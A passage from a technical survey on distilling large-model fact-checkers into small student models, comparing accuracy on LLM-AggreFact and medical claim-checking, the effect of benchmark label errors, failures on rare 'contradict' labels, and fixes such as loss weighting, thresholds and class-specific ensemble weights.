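| How2Judge and the human majority | 80.5% | 161 |

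Here the teacher's error rate $t$ is 17.0% and the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher $d$ is 9.5%, so the student's error rate must lie between 7.5% and 26.5%. It is 19.5%, which means the student agrees with people only 2.5 points less often than the teacher does.

Because there are only two labels, exactly one model was right in each of the 19 cases where they differed. The student made 39 errors and GPT-5 made 34, so the student was wrong in 12 of those cases and right in the other 7. It therefore disagreed with 21% of GPT-5's wrong verdicts but only 7% of its right ones. If the disagreements had been unrelated to GPT-5's mistakes, the student's error rate would have been about 23%. The models probably differ mostly on borderline cases, where GPT-5 is also more likely to be wrong.

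The 2.5-point loss is very uncertain. A fair coin would split 19 cases at least as unevenly as 12 to 7 about 36% of the time, and a 95% interval for the loss runs from roughly −2 to 7 points. The human labels are also an imperfect reference. Krippendorff's alpha among the three annotators was only 0.593, even after Chang and colleagues rewrote the training material and chose the annotators who did best in a qualification test. Individual annotators agreed with the others 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, so GPT-5's agreement is just below that of a single careful person, and How2Judge's is a little lower still.

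Such a loss may not matter when developers use the judge to compare models. Chang and colleagues scored the same set of commercial models with How2Judge, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and got the same ranking from each judge. Many individual errors can have little effect on an average over thousands of cases, but averaging does not protect a patient who reads one wrongly approved claim.

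Ye and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of a student with its own teacher on factuality checking itself. Their 0.6-billion-parameter student scores 73.6 on LLM-AggreFact, against 76.3 for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student scores lower on all eleven datasets, and the gap ranges from 1.1 points on LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, to 6.0 points on a set of meeting summaries. A deficit this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. The student also trails its teacher by 5.4 points on FacTax-Benchmark.

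These scores give $s$ and $t$ but barely constrain $d$. With both labels weighted equally, the error rates are 26.4% and 23.7%, so the models could disagree on anywhere from 2.7% to about half of the claims.

The loss is larger on unfamiliar claims. A version of the student trained without supervised examples from LLM-AggreFact scored 14 points below the teacher. The measured loss also depends on the teacher's prompt. When the teacher was asked directly whether a claim was supported, without splitting it into facts or following the reading-test routine, it scored 74.7, about one point above the finished student.

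### LLM-AggreFact from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the loss seemed close to zero. The 770-million-parameter student in *MiniCheck* scored 74.7 in balanced accuracy across ten human-labelled datasets, while GPT-4, which helped write the student's training cases, scored 75.3. The student was about 400 times cheaper to run.

The benchmark then gained an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, so later averages are not directly comparable with those two. On the eleven datasets, the same student scores 75.0. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reported that a newer MiniCheck with seven billion parameters had taken first place, ahead of much larger prompted models. Bespoke Labs had trained it on synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B. It scored 77.4, 1.5 points above GPT-4o. For a while, then, a small checker had better average accuracy than a leading commercial model.

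By November 2026, new systems had overtaken both. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the current leaders and also test a frontier model, which they don't name. The table combines their figures with those that Ye and colleagues published in May:

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy, eleven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 |
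| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 7 billion | 77.4 |
| FactCG | 0.4 billion | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 0.77 billion | 75.0 |
| Student of Ye and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 73.6 |
| Frontier model, prompted (2026) | not stated | 79.6 (on a sample) |
| GPT-4o, prompted (2024) | not stated | 75.9 |

The nimble models and Clef are "decision models", a type that several companies released in 2026. They return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Their scores show what models of this size can achieve, whether or not they were distilled from a larger model.

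The frontier model's score comes from a sample of 2,992 claims, about a tenth of the benchmark. Hobbs and Hinson ran three other systems on the sample and the full benchmark, and all scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher on the sample. The frontier model would therefore probably score about 79 on the full benchmark.

The accuracy gap between small checkers and prompted frontier models depends on the checker's size. At 27 billion parameters there is no measurable gap. At seven to nine billion, the size of MedRAGChecker's students, the best checkers are one or two points behind, whereas MiniCheck was ahead of GPT-4o. Below one billion, FactCG and the original MiniCheck student are now about three and a half to four points behind, compared with 0.6 points in 2024. Prompted frontier models have gained about three points since GPT-4o, but Bespoke Labs' current nine-billion-parameter model is only 0.4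 points better than its old MiniCheck.

The smaller differences are weak evidence that one system is more accurate than another. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system they tested, which combines the frontier model with two decision models. They asked the frontier model about each claim only once, with a single prompt, and another prompt might have raised its score. Their 95% interval for their own system is about two points wide on the full benchmark, while the top five published systems are within one point of each other. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

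Models with similar overall scores can make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found this with a cheap decision model and a frontier model, which were statistically tied on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. A later section covers which labels small checkers get wrong.

### Fine-tuned encoders against large models on citations

Checking whether a scientific paper supports the sentence that cites it is a harder test. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared nine encoders with nine LLMs on this task. They fine-tuned the encoders on 1,154 citations that experts had labelled accurate, minor error or major error. The LLMs received instructions but no examples. All 18 models judged the same 144 test citations.

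| Macro-F1 | Nine encoders | Nine LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Average, automatic inputs | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Range, automatic inputs | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.69 |
| Best model, inputs prepared by people | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The averages are equal, but this reflects the choice of LLMs more than the accuracy of small models in general. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.36, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano both scored 0.69. A developer would choose one of the better LLMs as a teacher, and these scored 0.09 higher than the best encoder. The gap grew to 0.13 when the claims and evidence had been prepared by people.

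He and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini may have had an unfair advantage with the automatic inputs, because it had also rewritten the claims and selected the evidence. That can't explain its whole lead, since Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 0.67 on inputs prepared the same way. The small test set is a bigger worry, especially because He and colleagues report each model's best result from several ways of preparing the inputs.

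The encoders learned from human labels, so the experiment compares small models with large ones but doesn't measure how much accuracy distillation loses. Rewriting the claims and retrieving better evidence raised the encoders' average from 0.44 to 0.56, a bigger gain than switching from the best encoder to the best LLM would bring.

### Errors in the benchmark labels

All these comparisons treat the human labels as correct. Seo and colleagues tested that assumption on 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four large models judged every example. When a model contradicted the human label, three LLM judges examined its reasoning. If all three approved, the example went to two human annotators, who checked 344 examples by hand at about four minutes each.

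The annotators found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the collection) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). The model was wrong on the remaining 68. One ambiguous example depends on whether "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football team. Both names refer to Manchester United, but the article doesn't say so, and an annotator who didn't know it could reasonably reject the claim. In other cases, the document gives a figure such as 1000.3 and the claim rounds it to 1000.

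Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the rankings:

| Checker | Original labels (macro-F1) | Cleaned labels (macro-F1) | Ambiguous examples only (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5 (32B) | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |

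MiniCheck was 0.7 points ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with the original labels, but 4.2 points behind with the cleaned ones. The gap grew to 7.5 points when Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to o1's prompt. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard ranks models without such examples. MiniCheck fell behind mostly on complex claims. The prompted o1 led by 3.4 points on the examples from LLM-AggreFact, but by 10.4 on HoVer and 15.8 on CoverBench.

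The cleaning process probably favours large models somewhat. Annotators reviewed an example only if at least one of four large models had contradicted its label, so wrong labels that matched all four models' answers remain. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but o1 and Claude probably give many of the same answers. This also helps to explain why o1 scored 9.4, far below chance, on the ambiguous examples, which are in that set because models like o1 contradicted their labels.

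Seo and colleagues warn that the combined 16% also doesn't apply to the full datasets. They had already removed about 42% of the examples because the claims couldn't be verified as written, and they had balanced the labels.

### How wrong labels hide a teacher's lead

Suppose a benchmark with two labels has a share $e$ of wrong labels. A checker's true accuracy is $a$, and on a share $w$ of all claims it makes the same mistake as the label. The benchmark gives it undeserved credit for those claims. It also marks the checker wrong on the other mislabelled claims, a share $e - w$, where the checker is right. The measured accuracy $m$ is therefore

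$$m = a - (e - w) + w = a - e + 2w$$

Subtracting the student's score from the teacher's gives

$$m_T - m_S = (a_T - a_S) - 2(w_S - w_T)$$

Each point by which the student shares more of the annotators' mistakes than the teacher does takes two points off the teacher's measured lead. For example, take 1,000 claims, 100 of them mislabelled:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 correctly labelled claims | 810 | 800 |
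| Right on the 100 mislabelled claims | 90 | 50 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Measured accuracy | 82% | 85% |

The teacher is five points better, but the benchmark puts it three points behind.

Purely random label errors can't reverse a ranking. If a checker is equally accurate on mislabelled and correctly labelled claims, $w = e(1-a)$ and the measured lead is the true lead multiplied by $1 - 2e$. With 6.7% of labels wrong, a five-point lead would appear as 4.3 points. When cleaning reverses a ranking, as it did for o1 and MiniCheck, the model that fell must have shared more of the annotators' mistaken judgements. The football example suggests that a small model that knows less about the world may reject the same claims as an annotator who doesn't know the team's nickname, and the wrong labels would count those rejections as correct.

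Since $w$ lies between 0 and $e$, label errors can shift a measured lead by up to $2e$ in either direction, or about 13 points at an error rate of 6.7%. Real shifts should be much smaller, but a difference of one or two points on LLM-AggreFact is still well within the range that label errors could produce.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They then reviewed cases where the two models and the dataset label didn't all agree, which were 41 of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 disputed summaries in SummEval. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval.

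The review raised both models' measured accuracy by 2.3 to 8.5 points. On QAGS-C, Gemini's errors fell from 29 to 9 and GPT-5 Mini's from 33 to 23, which widened Gemini's lead from 1.7 points under the original labels to 6.0. On SummEval, GPT-5 Mini's lead shrank from 1.8 points to 0.3, assuming the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the reviewed ones.

The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they could see each model's explanation while they decided, so fluent arguments for wrong verdicts may sometimes have persuaded them. They ruled that the summary contained an error in 83% of the disputed QAGS-C cases, which raised the share of flawed summaries in that dataset from 51.9% to 56.2%. In Seo and colleagues' collection, most corrections went the other way, from unsupported to supported, so developers can't apply a simple adjustment to benchmark scores.

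Parts of LLM-AggreFact may already fail to separate good checkers from mediocre ones. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by specialists, an early ChatGPT model scored 57.2, GPT-4o 59.6 and the 2026 frontier model 60.3, where guessing would give 50. Over the same period, scores on RAGTruth rose from 75.6 to 88.6. ExpertQA may be very hard, but some of its labels are also doubtful. Of the 100 ExpertQA examples that Seo and colleagues sampled, 14 were ambiguous, and after cleaning, the number labeled "unsupported" fell from 50 to 29. If many of the remaining labels are doubtful too, even a much better teacher would gain little there.

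A developer can measure the loss from distillation without a public benchmark. Because $s - t = b - c$, the difference in accuracy between student and teacher depends only on the claims where they disagree. At 90% fidelity, 1,000 claims from the checker's intended use would produce about 100 disagreements, and people need to judge only those, preferably without knowing which model gave which label. The estimated loss would be accurate to about two percentage points either way. Measuring how often both models are wrong requires a separate sample of the claims on which they agree.

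## Which labels the student gets wrong

An overall score mostly reflects the most common label, so a student can score well while failing on rarer ones. In medicine the rare label is often "contradict", which is also the one that should stop an answer from reaching a patient. In MedRAGChecker, Ji and colleagues report a separate F1 score for each label, which makes the problem clear.

### Scores by label in MedRAGChecker

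| Student | Accuracy | F1, entail | F1, neutral | F1, contradict | Macro-F1 as printed | Mean of the three F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 83.7% | 40.1 | 94.9 | 42.4 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 85.6% | 50.3 | 94.5 | 27.3 | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 81.2% | 46.3 | 92.9 | 23.4 | 49.7 | 54.2 |

These scores measure fidelity to GPT-4.1, whose neutral labels the students reproduce very well and whose other labels they reproduce badly. If the student and GPT-4.1 agree on $c$ contradictions, and $d$ further claims get that label from only one of them, the F1 formula becomes

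$$F1 = \frac{2c}{2c+d}, \qquad \frac{d}{c} = \frac{2(1-F1)}{F1}$$

For every contradiction that Meditron3-8B and GPT-4.1 both flag, about 6.5 others are flagged by only one of the two. For Med-Qwen2-7B, the best of the three on this label, the corresponding ratio with GPT-4.1 is 2.7.

Accuracy stays above 80% because most of the test claims are neutral. Ji and colleagues don't give the exact share, but it can be estimated from the scores. Accuracy is a weighted average of the three F1 scores, and each label's weight is the average of its share among the student's labels and its share among the teacher's. If all three students were tested on the same claims, the accuracies in the table imply that about 76% to 84% of the test labels are neutral. A checker that labeled every claim neutral would be right about 80% of the time, only one to six points less often than the trained students.

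The test set's mix of labels differs from the one in MedRAGChecker's main results, where GPT-4.1 labels 58% to 70% of claims as entail. The students' precision on entail could be considerably higher there simply because the label is more common, while their precision on neutral would be lower.

None of the printed macro-F1 scores equals the mean of the three label scores, and Med42-Llama3-8B's is ten points too high. The alternative formula that Opitz and Burst describe can't explain this, because it never gives less than the plain mean, and two of the printed scores are below it. Ji and colleagues may have averaged over the four question sets in a way they don't describe.

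The discrepancy matters because Ji and colleagues recommend Med42-Llama3-8B to developers who can run only one student, partly for having the best macro-F1. Med-Qwen2-7B ranks first by the plain mean, and its F1 on contradict is 15 points higher than Med42-Llama3-8B's.

### The effect on the safety report

MedRAGChecker reports a safety-critical error rate for each model that writes answers. This is the share of claims labelled contradict among those about drugs and diseases or drugs and side effects. The table compares GPT-4.1 with the three students combined, averaged over the four question sets and without the knowledge graph:

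| Model that wrote the answers | Contradict, all claims: GPT-4.1 | Contradict, all claims: students | Safety-critical errors: GPT-4.1 | Safety-critical errors: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 21.8% | 20.7% | 29.9% | 19.6% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 18.1% | 24.3% | 29.8% | 28.9% |
| Meditron3-8B | 20.6% | 14.6% | 41.8% | 29.0% |

Out of 100 safety-critical claims in Med-Qwen2-7B's answers, GPT-4.1 flags about 30 and the students about 20. The overall contradiction rate gives no warning of this, since it differs by only 1.1 points. If both checked the same claims, the students missed at least ten of GPT-4.1's flags, and more if they also flagged claims that GPT-4.1 accepted. (Some of the gap may come from claim extraction, because small models also do that step in the student pipeline.)

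A developer who used the students instead of GPT-4.1 would also draw a different conclusion about which model is safest. By GPT-4.1's labels, Med-Qwen2-7B and Med42-Llama3-8B are equally safe and Meditron3-8B is clearly worse. By the students' labels, Med-Qwen2-7B is clearly the safest and the other two are tied.

The students may not be the ones in error, because nobody checked these labels by hand and GPT-4.1 seems to overuse "contradict" on the Reddit questions. The absolute rates are also doubtful, since in another table in the paper they are between 5.9% and 9.5% for the complete system. But a safety report that changes this much with the checker isn't a sound basis for choosing a medical model.

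### Better accuracy without a single refuted claim

In Feng (2026), *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, a change to the training data improved every overall score, but the student became nearly useless for checking claims. Feng trained a very small student, with 64 million parameters, on two tasks about restaurants. In the first, the student used evidence from reviews to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In the second, it decided whether the evidence was good enough to answer a request for a recommendation or to abstain.

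Three open teacher models each answered all 4,330 training cases. Feng then used 353 human-labeled cases to fit a simple statistical model, called a gate, that estimates whether each answer's decision is correct. Feng compared eight ways of training the same student, including training directly on the available labels, on all the teachers' answers, on only the answers that passed the gate, and on those answers weighted by their estimated chance of being correct.

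Compared with using all the answers, filtering and weighting raised accuracy from 0.468 to 0.634, a gain of 0.166, and macro-F1 from 0.345 to 0.477. The recall on each label, averaged over three training runs, shows where the gain came from:

| Correct label | Test cases | Recall, all answers | Recall, filtered and weighted | Change in correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 44 | 78.8% | 3.0% | −33 |
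| Refuted | 34 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Not enough information | 89 | 64.4% | 95.5% | +28 |
| Answer | 33 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Abstain | 67 | 0% | 74.6% | +50 |

The student improved by declining more often, but its accuracy on the 167 claims alone fell from about 55% to 52%. In two of the three runs, it answered "not enough information" every time, which would score 53%.

The student trained on all the answers also found no refuted claims, so filtering didn't cause that failure. But filtering didn't help, and it rejected every teacher's answer for 227 of the 1,122 training claims with the reference label "refuted" (20%), compared with only 5% of supported claims and 2% of those without enough information. In these cases, Feng kept the best rejected answer. After filtering, only 815 training claims still had "refuted" as their target.

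The decision rule also contributed, because the student could call a claim supported or refuted only if that label had a probability of at least 0.55. In the two runs where it never used either label, their highest probabilities were 0.542 and 0.545. A lower threshold would have produced some supported or refuted verdicts, though not necessarily correct ones.

Feng notes that these results cover one student, one subject and one set of teacher answers. The student has less than a hundredth as many parameters as MedRAGChecker's. It found none of the 34 refuted claims, which is compatible with a true recall of up to about 8%. The experiment shows that accuracy and macro-F1 can both rise by more than 13 points while a checker loses its ability to confirm claims and never gains the ability to refute them, but it doesn't show that filtering generally harms rare labels.

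### Why the rarer labels suffer

Part of the cause is simple arithmetic. Suppose that 80% of training claims are neutral, 15% entail and 5% contradict. (This mix is invented, but it is close to what MedRAGChecker's scores imply.) For a claim and evidence $x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{contradict} \mid x)}{P(\text{neutral} \mid x)} = \frac{0.05}{0.80} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{contradict})}{P(x \mid \text{neutral})}$$

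The student chooses "contradict" over "neutral" only when the text is at least 16 times more typical of a contradiction than of a neutral case. If the two labels were equally common, any ratio above 1 would be enough. Always choosing the most probable label maximizes accuracy, so this behavior is not a malfunction. A student that has seen few contradictions also recognizes them poorly, so it rarely finds strong enough evidence to choose "contradict".

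Contradictions are often subtle, too. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the claim is that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. The retrieved text says aspirin reduces fever, but later mentions Reye's syndrome and advises against aspirin. The checker gave "entail" a score of 0.93. Most of the claim's words appear in the text, and the warning is only a few words long.

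In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter student on GPT-4o-mini's reasoning and sorted its errors. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, 32.8% of the errors involved negation or the timing of events, and another 41.4% came from too much caution. For example, the student rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. On general text, its most common mistake was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document. These categories rest on the researchers' judgement, but they suggest that the same student can be too strict on scientific claims and too lenient on others.

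Truncated evidence may be an even bigger problem for MedRAGChecker. At about 1.4 tokens per word, its 1,024-token limit leaves room for roughly 730 words, or three of the eight PubMedQA passages at their median length. Removing passages can turn entail or contradict into neutral, but it can't change the label of a claim that was already neutral given all eight.

To see how large the effect could be, imagine a checker that never misjudges the text it reads, but reads only three of eight passages. Let 80% of the claims be neutral, and let every other claim depend on a single passage that is equally likely to be any of the eight. The checker then labels five eighths of those claims neutral:

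| | Perfect checker, three of eight passages | MedRAGChecker's students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 81.2–85.6% |
| F1, neutral | 92.8 | 92.9–94.9 |
| F1, entail | 54.5 | 40.1–50.3 |
| F1, contradict | 54.5 | 23.4–42.4 |

Truncation alone could therefore produce much of the pattern. The real effect is probably smaller, because search systems tend to put the best passages first, several passages may support the same claim, and some of the other question sets have shorter passages. Ji and colleagues may also have shortened the evidence in an earlier step. Repeating the test with a longer limit would be an easy way to settle the question.

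The choice of starting model matters as well. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested three small models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims without training them. The models read the five most relevant sentences for each claim. The last three columns show how they labelled the 152 contradicted claims (some counts are rounded from percentages):

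| Model | Accuracy, all claims | "Contradict" (correct) | "Not enough evidence" | "Support" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 59 | 61 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 122 | 28 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 41 | 54 | 57 |

Llama 3.1 is slightly more accurate than Qwen3 overall but finds half as many contradictions. It also labels 32 contradicted claims "support", the most dangerous error, while Qwen3 does so twice. All the contradicted claims came from one source dataset and all the claims without enough evidence came from another, so differences between the datasets may have influenced the results. Even so, a developer should compare possible students on contradictions before training any of them.

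### Adding examples, resampling and weighting

The most direct remedy is to collect more contradictions. A large model can write them, but students trained on planted errors don't always do better on real ones. *Med-V1* (2026), a small biomedical checker, relies less on planted errors. LLMs write each claim based on one paper, and a search finds other papers on the same subject, some of which support the claim while others contradict it. A panel of LLMs labels each pair of claim and paper. On 100 pairs, grouped into three labels, the panel matched the human consensus 87 times, compared with 73 to 78 times for each individual annotator.

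*Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation* (2025) added automatically generated negation examples to the training data of a small entailment model. The resulting model reached 91.3% accuracy on contradictions, the highest of the versions compared.

If no new examples are available, a developer can change the mix of the old ones. With 1,000 claims in the invented mix, discarding claims with the more common labels until all three labels were equally frequent would leave only 150. Repeating the 50 contradictions until they matched the neutral claims would show the student each one 16 times per pass through the data, or 48 times in three passes, which makes the student more likely to memorize them.

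A weighted loss has a similar effect without changing the data. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a system for classifying politicians' answers, uses the standard weights

$$w_i = \frac{N}{C\,n_i}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -w_y \log p_y$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $C$ the number of labels, $n_i$ the number of examples with label $i$, and $y$ the correct label. For the invented mix, the weights are 0.42 for neutral, 2.22 for entail and 6.67 for contradict. One contradiction counts as much as 16 neutral claims, which exactly cancels the factor of 16 above.

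The cost is that the student's probabilities no longer mean what they appear to. If the true probabilities for a claim are $p_k$, the weighted loss is lowest when the student outputs

$$q_k = \frac{w_k\,p_k}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}$$

| | Entail | Neutral | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Output after weighted training | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The student now labels the claim "contradict" with apparent confidence, although 85 of 100 such labels would be wrong. In theory, dividing each output by its weight and rescaling restores the true probabilities, but a real student fits the formula only approximately.

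Resampling distorts probabilities in the same direction. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews a method for generating artificial examples of rare classes. It reports that logistic regression models trained on resampled data greatly overestimated the probability of the rare class. Resampling did not improve how well the models ranked cases, and shifting the decision threshold balanced false positives and false negatives at least as well. None of the 71 experimental studies in the review measured calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the distortion grew steadily with the amount of oversampling. These results come from simpler models trained on structured data, so the size of the effect may differ in a language model, but the cause is the same in both, because the model learns the wrong base rates.

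Another variant, focal loss, multiplies the weighted loss by $(1-p_y)^2$, where $p_y$ is the probability the student assigns to the example's label. This factor is 0.0025 when $p_y$ is 0.95 and 0.49 when it is 0.30, so training concentrates on difficult examples. This is risky in distillation because claims that the teacher labelled wrongly also look difficult, and focal loss gives those labels extra influence.

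Weighting also can't add contradictions that the teacher missed. *Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) notes that a teacher trained on unbalanced data passes its bias to the student, and describes methods that reweight the teacher's soft labels towards rare classes. Reweighting may help if the teacher gave the right label a probability of 0.3, but not if that probability was close to zero.

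### Separate thresholds

A developer can also leave the training alone and change the rule that turns probabilities into labels. Suppose that missing a contradiction is $m$ times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging a claim is then worthwhile if

$$p_{\text{contradict}} > \frac{1}{1+m}$$

With $m = 9$ the threshold is 0.1, so the checker would flag the claim in the table above, whose true probability of contradiction is 0.15. It would raise as many false alarms for such claims as the weighted student does. But it would still report the probability as 0.15, so a reviewer would know how seriously to take the flag, and the developer could change the threshold without retraining. Adjusting the threshold is therefore the better first choice whenever the student's probabilities are accessible.

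However, the threshold has to suit the data. *MiniCheck* raised the balanced accuracy of SummaC-CV, an older checker, from 62.1 to 71.3 by tuning the checker's threshold for each dataset. Tuning also requires enough examples with the rare label, which a small random sample won't contain.

Results on validation data may not carry over either. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) fine-tuned a model to check claims containing numbers. Between validation and the test set, its F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.23 on true claims, from 0.82 to 0.32 on conflicting claims, and from 0.93 to 0.73 on false claims. Thresholds tuned on that validation set would have had little value on the test set.

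A bad rule for turning scores into labels can make a usable model unreliable. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tested a small entailment encoder that scored each sentence separately. To keep unrelated sentences from outweighing a relevant one, they ignored the "neutral" scores and compared the total for "entail" with the total for "contradict". The encoder found 89% of the contradictions, but only 15% of its "contradict" labels were right, and it recognized only 5% of the claims without enough evidence. In most of those errors, the encoder had assigned over 90% of the probability to "neutral", so the label depended on the small remainder.

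### Merging neutral and contradict

*MiniCheck* avoids the problem by having no separate label for contradictions. It relabels both the neutral and the contradict examples in its human-written training data as "unsupported", so the student learns only one boundary and doesn't depend on a few contradiction examples. A developer who plans to remove every unsupported claim doesn't need a separate label for contradictions.

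For anyone who needs to tell contradictions from missing evidence, merging can reverse a comparison between models. The last column of this table follows from the error counts that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues report:

| Model | Contradictions found | Macro-F1, three labels | Balanced accuracy, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 72.0 | 82.9 |
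| Mistral 7B | 27% | 63.9 | 81.0 |

Qwen3 scores highest of the three when contradictions and missing evidence have separate labels, and lowest when the two are merged. It accepts only 63% of the supported claims, and the merged score doesn't measure how well it tells contradictions from missing evidence. A developer who chose a medical checker by its score on a two-label benchmark like LLM-AggreFact could easily pick one that misses most contradictions.

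A compromise is to first predict whether the evidence settles the claim and, if it does, whether it supports or refutes the claim. Feng's student model had a separate output for each of these questions and still identified no refuted claims, so the structure alone isn't enough.

Merging also wouldn't change the students' F1 scores on entail (40.1 to 50.3), the other weak label in MedRAGChecker, because a claim that a student wrongly labels neutral or contradict would still be wrongly labeled "unsupported" after the merge.

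## Weighting each student by its reliability on each label

Of MedRAGChecker's three students, Med-Qwen2-7B agrees most closely with GPT-4.1 on contradictions, and Med42-Llama3-8B does so on entailed claims. Ji and colleagues therefore run all three on every claim and combine their probabilities, giving each student more weight on the labels it handles well.

### The rule

Let $p_m(y)$ be the probability that student $m$ gives to label $y$ for a certain claim, and let $F1_m^{(y)}$ be its F1 on that label in the development data. The student's class-specific weight is its share of all the students' F1 scores on the label, and the ensemble picks the label with the largest weighted sum:

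$$w_m^{(y)} = \frac{F1_m^{(y)}}{\sum_{m'} F1_{m'}^{(y)}}, \qquad\qquad \hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_m w_m^{(y)}\, p_m(y)$$

The development scores aren't published, but the test scores give a rough idea of the weights:

| Student | Weight, entail | Weight, neutral | Weight, contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 0.293 | 0.336 | 0.455 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 0.368 | 0.335 | 0.293 |
| Meditron3-8B | 0.339 | 0.329 | 0.251 |

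Equal weighting would give each student a weight of 0.333. The neutral weights are almost exactly that and the entail weights are close, so the rule differs noticeably from a plain average only on "contradict".

The weights for each label add up to 1, so if all three students give the same probabilities, the ensemble returns them unchanged. The rule therefore changes only how much each student's probability for "contradict" counts, whereas a weighted training loss makes "contradict" more likely in general. Making the weights add up to 1 also means that they depend only on the ratios between the students' scores. Students with F1 scores of 10, 20 and 30 on a label get the same weights as students with 30, 60 and 90, so a label that every student handles badly counts as much as one that they all handle well.

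Similar rules exist in other fields. *BEACON* (2026), a system for deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, gives each model a single weight based on its overall validation F1. *Automated Bi-Fold Weighted Ensemble Algorithms and its Application to Brain Tumor Detection* (2024) computes weights from the F1 score of every class. *Classy Ensemble* (2023) lets only the models with the best validation accuracy on a class vote for that class.

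### A case that the weights decide

Suppose that Med-Qwen2-7B notices a warning in the evidence and the other two students mostly overlook it (the probabilities are invented):

| | Entail | Neutral | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Meditron3-8B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Plain average | **0.440** | 0.133 | 0.427 |
| One weight per student | **0.436** | 0.133 | 0.432 |
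| One weight per student and label | 0.453 | 0.133 | **0.473** |

The last row comes from the class-specific weights:

$$\text{entail: } 0.293 \times 0.22 + 0.368 \times 0.55 + 0.339 \times 0.55 = 0.453$$

$$\text{contradict: } 0.455 \times 0.68 + 0.293 \times 0.30 + 0.251 \times 0.30 = 0.473$$

A plain average accepts the claim, and so does a rule like the one in *BEACON*, here weighting each student only by its mean F1. Med-Qwen2-7B is only slightly better than the others overall, so it gets little extra influence. The class-specific weights reject the claim because they give this student more influence on contradictions, where it is much better.

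This case is close, though, and the weights rarely matter in cases that aren't. Suppose Med-Qwen2-7B is completely certain of a contradiction, and the other two students divide their probability between "neutral" and "contradict". With equal weights, the other two outvote it if each gives "neutral" more than 75%. With the class-specific weights, they can still outvote it, but each needs to give "neutral" about 83%.

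The three sums in the last row add up to 1.06, so they aren't probabilities. With these weights the total can range from 0.84 to 1.16, depending on the probabilities each student assigns to the labels. This doesn't affect which label is chosen. But MedRAGChecker also passes the ensemble's probability of "entail" to its knowledge-graph check, which can change a verdict only if that probability is above 0.7. A developer who copies the rule should first divide each sum by the total, a step that Ji and colleagues don't describe.

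### What the ensemble gains

| | Best single student | Ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.6% (Med42) | 87.4% | +1.8 |
| F1, entail | 50.3 (Med42) | 52.8 | +2.5 |
| F1, neutral | 94.9 (Med-Qwen2) | 95.0 | +0.1 |
| F1, contradict | 42.4 (Med-Qwen2) | 41.3 | −1.1 |
| Mean of the three F1 scores | 59.1 (Med-Qwen2) | 63.0 | +3.9 |

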